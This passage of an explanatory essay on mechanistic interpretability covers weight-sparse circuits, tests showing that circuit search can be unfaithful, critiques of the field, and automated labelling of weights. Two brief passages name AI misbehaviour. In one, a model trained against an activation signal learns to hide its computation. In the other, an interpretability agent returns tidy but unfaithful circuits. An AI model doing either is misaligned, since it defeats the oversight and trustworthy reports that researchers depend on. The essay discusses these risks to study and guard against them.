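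To find a circuit, the researchers removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping it good at one of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. One circuit, which determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, needs 12 nodes and nine connections.

Another decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and selects two if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should make the mistake of using only one closing bracket.

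The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full model. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way, though long lists could be difficult for other reasons.

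So reverse engineering one model produced a hypothesis about others, and a simple behavioural test supported it. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect to train a leading model this way. They have tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changing a feature in the first produces a matching change in the second. In one test, changing the sparse model's record of which kind of quotation mark had been used made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other kind.

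For any of this to work, sparsity has to shape the network while it learns. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from an already trained image model left the remaining weights more modular but made the circuits slightly larger.

### A small circuit that the model does not use

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of his three tasks. He then tried to make the circuit search fail.

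First, he gave the search a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a phrase about a man with "is" and a phrase about a woman with "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the search had evidently assembled a mechanism for something the model does not do.

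His second test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for the search, so a circuit could find the right word either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 searches that met Drori's standard returned circuits that almost always chose the wrong word.

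Drori concludes that the problem lies in the search and that sparse training may still be worthwhile. His version of the method may also be part of the problem. Gao and colleagues replaced removed activations with averages, but Drori switched early on to setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits for the same performance. He suspects that averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

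*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a different weakness. With a limit of 20 neurons, 14 of 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word. But in five of the 16 cases, removing the circuit left more than a fifth of that probability intact, so the model had other ways to reach the same answer.

### Is the mechanism the right level?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the ambitious goal of mechanistic interpretability rests on a mistaken view of neural networks. Large networks are complex systems, they say, so researchers should begin with patterns across many neurons, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule and psychologists explain decisions without tracing every neuron.

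Their best argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind can't capture a leading model. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short a description were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. Shortening the description also means dropping rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

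An explanation doesn't have to fit in anyone's head all at once, though. An engineer can look up one part of a machine without memorising the whole manual. A commenter on Gao's post objected that to be sure of an answer about one part, a person has to know that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it. Backup attention heads and heads that work against the right answer make this hard to know even in GPT-2.

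Hendrycks and Hiscott instead prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity for properties such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them. The compression argument applies to this too, because a single direction for honesty is a much shorter description than a circuit and so should leave out even more of the rare cases. The weather comparison also supports them less than it seems. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but they use equations for air and water that physicists can derive from the molecules' average behaviour. Learning mechanics aims at that kind of link between levels.

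Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In one example, researchers spent months on the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Potts thinks it is unfair to say that interpretability has produced no major innovations. He cites state space models, improved image transformers and better ways to steer language models. The Sonnet 4.5 result, which came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's article, is arguably a success for interpretability, but it used a direction across many neurons, which is the approach they recommend.

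Another reply on Gao's post gives the strongest reason not to rely on such directions alone. If developers train a model against a signal from its activations, they reward it for hiding whatever produces the signal. Someone who understands the mechanism might be able to correct the cause instead, and might notice if the model moved the computation elsewhere. No one yet understands a large model well enough to test this.

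### Rules for drawing conclusions

People on every side of this dispute need to know what an experiment entitles them to conclude. Hu and colleagues compare interpretability with neuroscience and propose one principle about measurement and five about inference:

| Principle | Illustration |
|---|---|
| 0. Ask how far the conclusion depends on the measurement | The score of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the ablation |
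| 1. Treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis | In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could read information about a task from a population of cells even after excluding the individually selective ones |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information that the system uses | Much of the human visual system carries information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people classify the object |
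| 3. Separate the fact that a part matters from what it does | Removing the shared unit affects both absolute-value networks, but it has a different role in each |
| 4. Separate the roles of the parts from how they work together | Two halves of a mouse's motor area can each restore the other |
| 5. Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the first choice | Autoencoders trained separately find different features, but the features can span similar regions of activation space |

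The mouse experiment shows why the fourth principle needs experiments of its own. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity on both sides of the area predicts what the movement will be. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. In 2016, Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could not have shown this, just as removing one induction head at a time did not reveal the spare heads.

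The principles help identify which step of an argument is missing, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. The dead-salmon paper's statistical comparison with random networks provides a more specific standard. The fifth principle concerns what stays the same across training runs, but explaining why it does would require a theory of training. Hu and colleagues also support their principles with examples they chose. A better test would be to score published claims against the principles, without knowing how the claims fared later, and then check whether those that skipped more steps were more likely to fail.

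### Labels by the thousand

Describing the parts of a network used to take so long that researchers could describe only a few. With AI agents such as the ones Goodfire used on Qwen, they can now describe many more. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's work to interpret each circuit, and they expect to need automation for larger circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, show how much depends on the checking. To label single weights, they set each one to zero in turn, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model for up to 100 short rules describing those places. A rule might be "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a letter".

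To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.002, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply. If that leaves a rise of 0.009, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, left no more than 25% outside, and applied to at most half of the text.

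Choosing the best of 100 rules makes it easy to find one that passes by luck. If a worthless rule has a 1% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 will pass is 63%. The researchers therefore tested each winning rule on text that the language model had not seen, first on one sample and then on ten:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
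|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the non-zero weights that the researchers sampled. Sparse models kept their advantage under the stricter test, and it grew in relative terms. But about 97% of the apparent successes disappeared in Pythia, and more than half disappeared even in the best sparse model, so most labels based on the first column alone would have been unreliable in all four models. The labels that survived describe only when a weight matters and don't explain its role, a limitation that Hu and colleagues warn about in their third principle.

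A program did all of this checking, so the work mostly takes computation rather than people's time. Scoring a rule takes two runs through the text, one with the weight restored where the rule applies and one with it restored elsewhere. Scoring 100 rules for one weight therefore takes 200 runs, and doing this for 50,000 weights takes ten million, not counting tests on new text. Checking how weights work together would take far more computation, since 50,000 weights form about 1.25 billion pairs.

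Faster agents could also make a bad test more harmful. Drori chose the ablation that gave smaller circuits and only later suspected that it had made them less faithful. An agent told to find small circuits that perform well would probably make the same choice, repeat it across thousands of tasks, and return circuits as tidy as the one for the nonsense task. Researchers could guard against this by mixing nonsense tasks in with the real ones without telling the agent which are which. If it explained both equally well, they would have little reason to trust its explanations of the real tasks.
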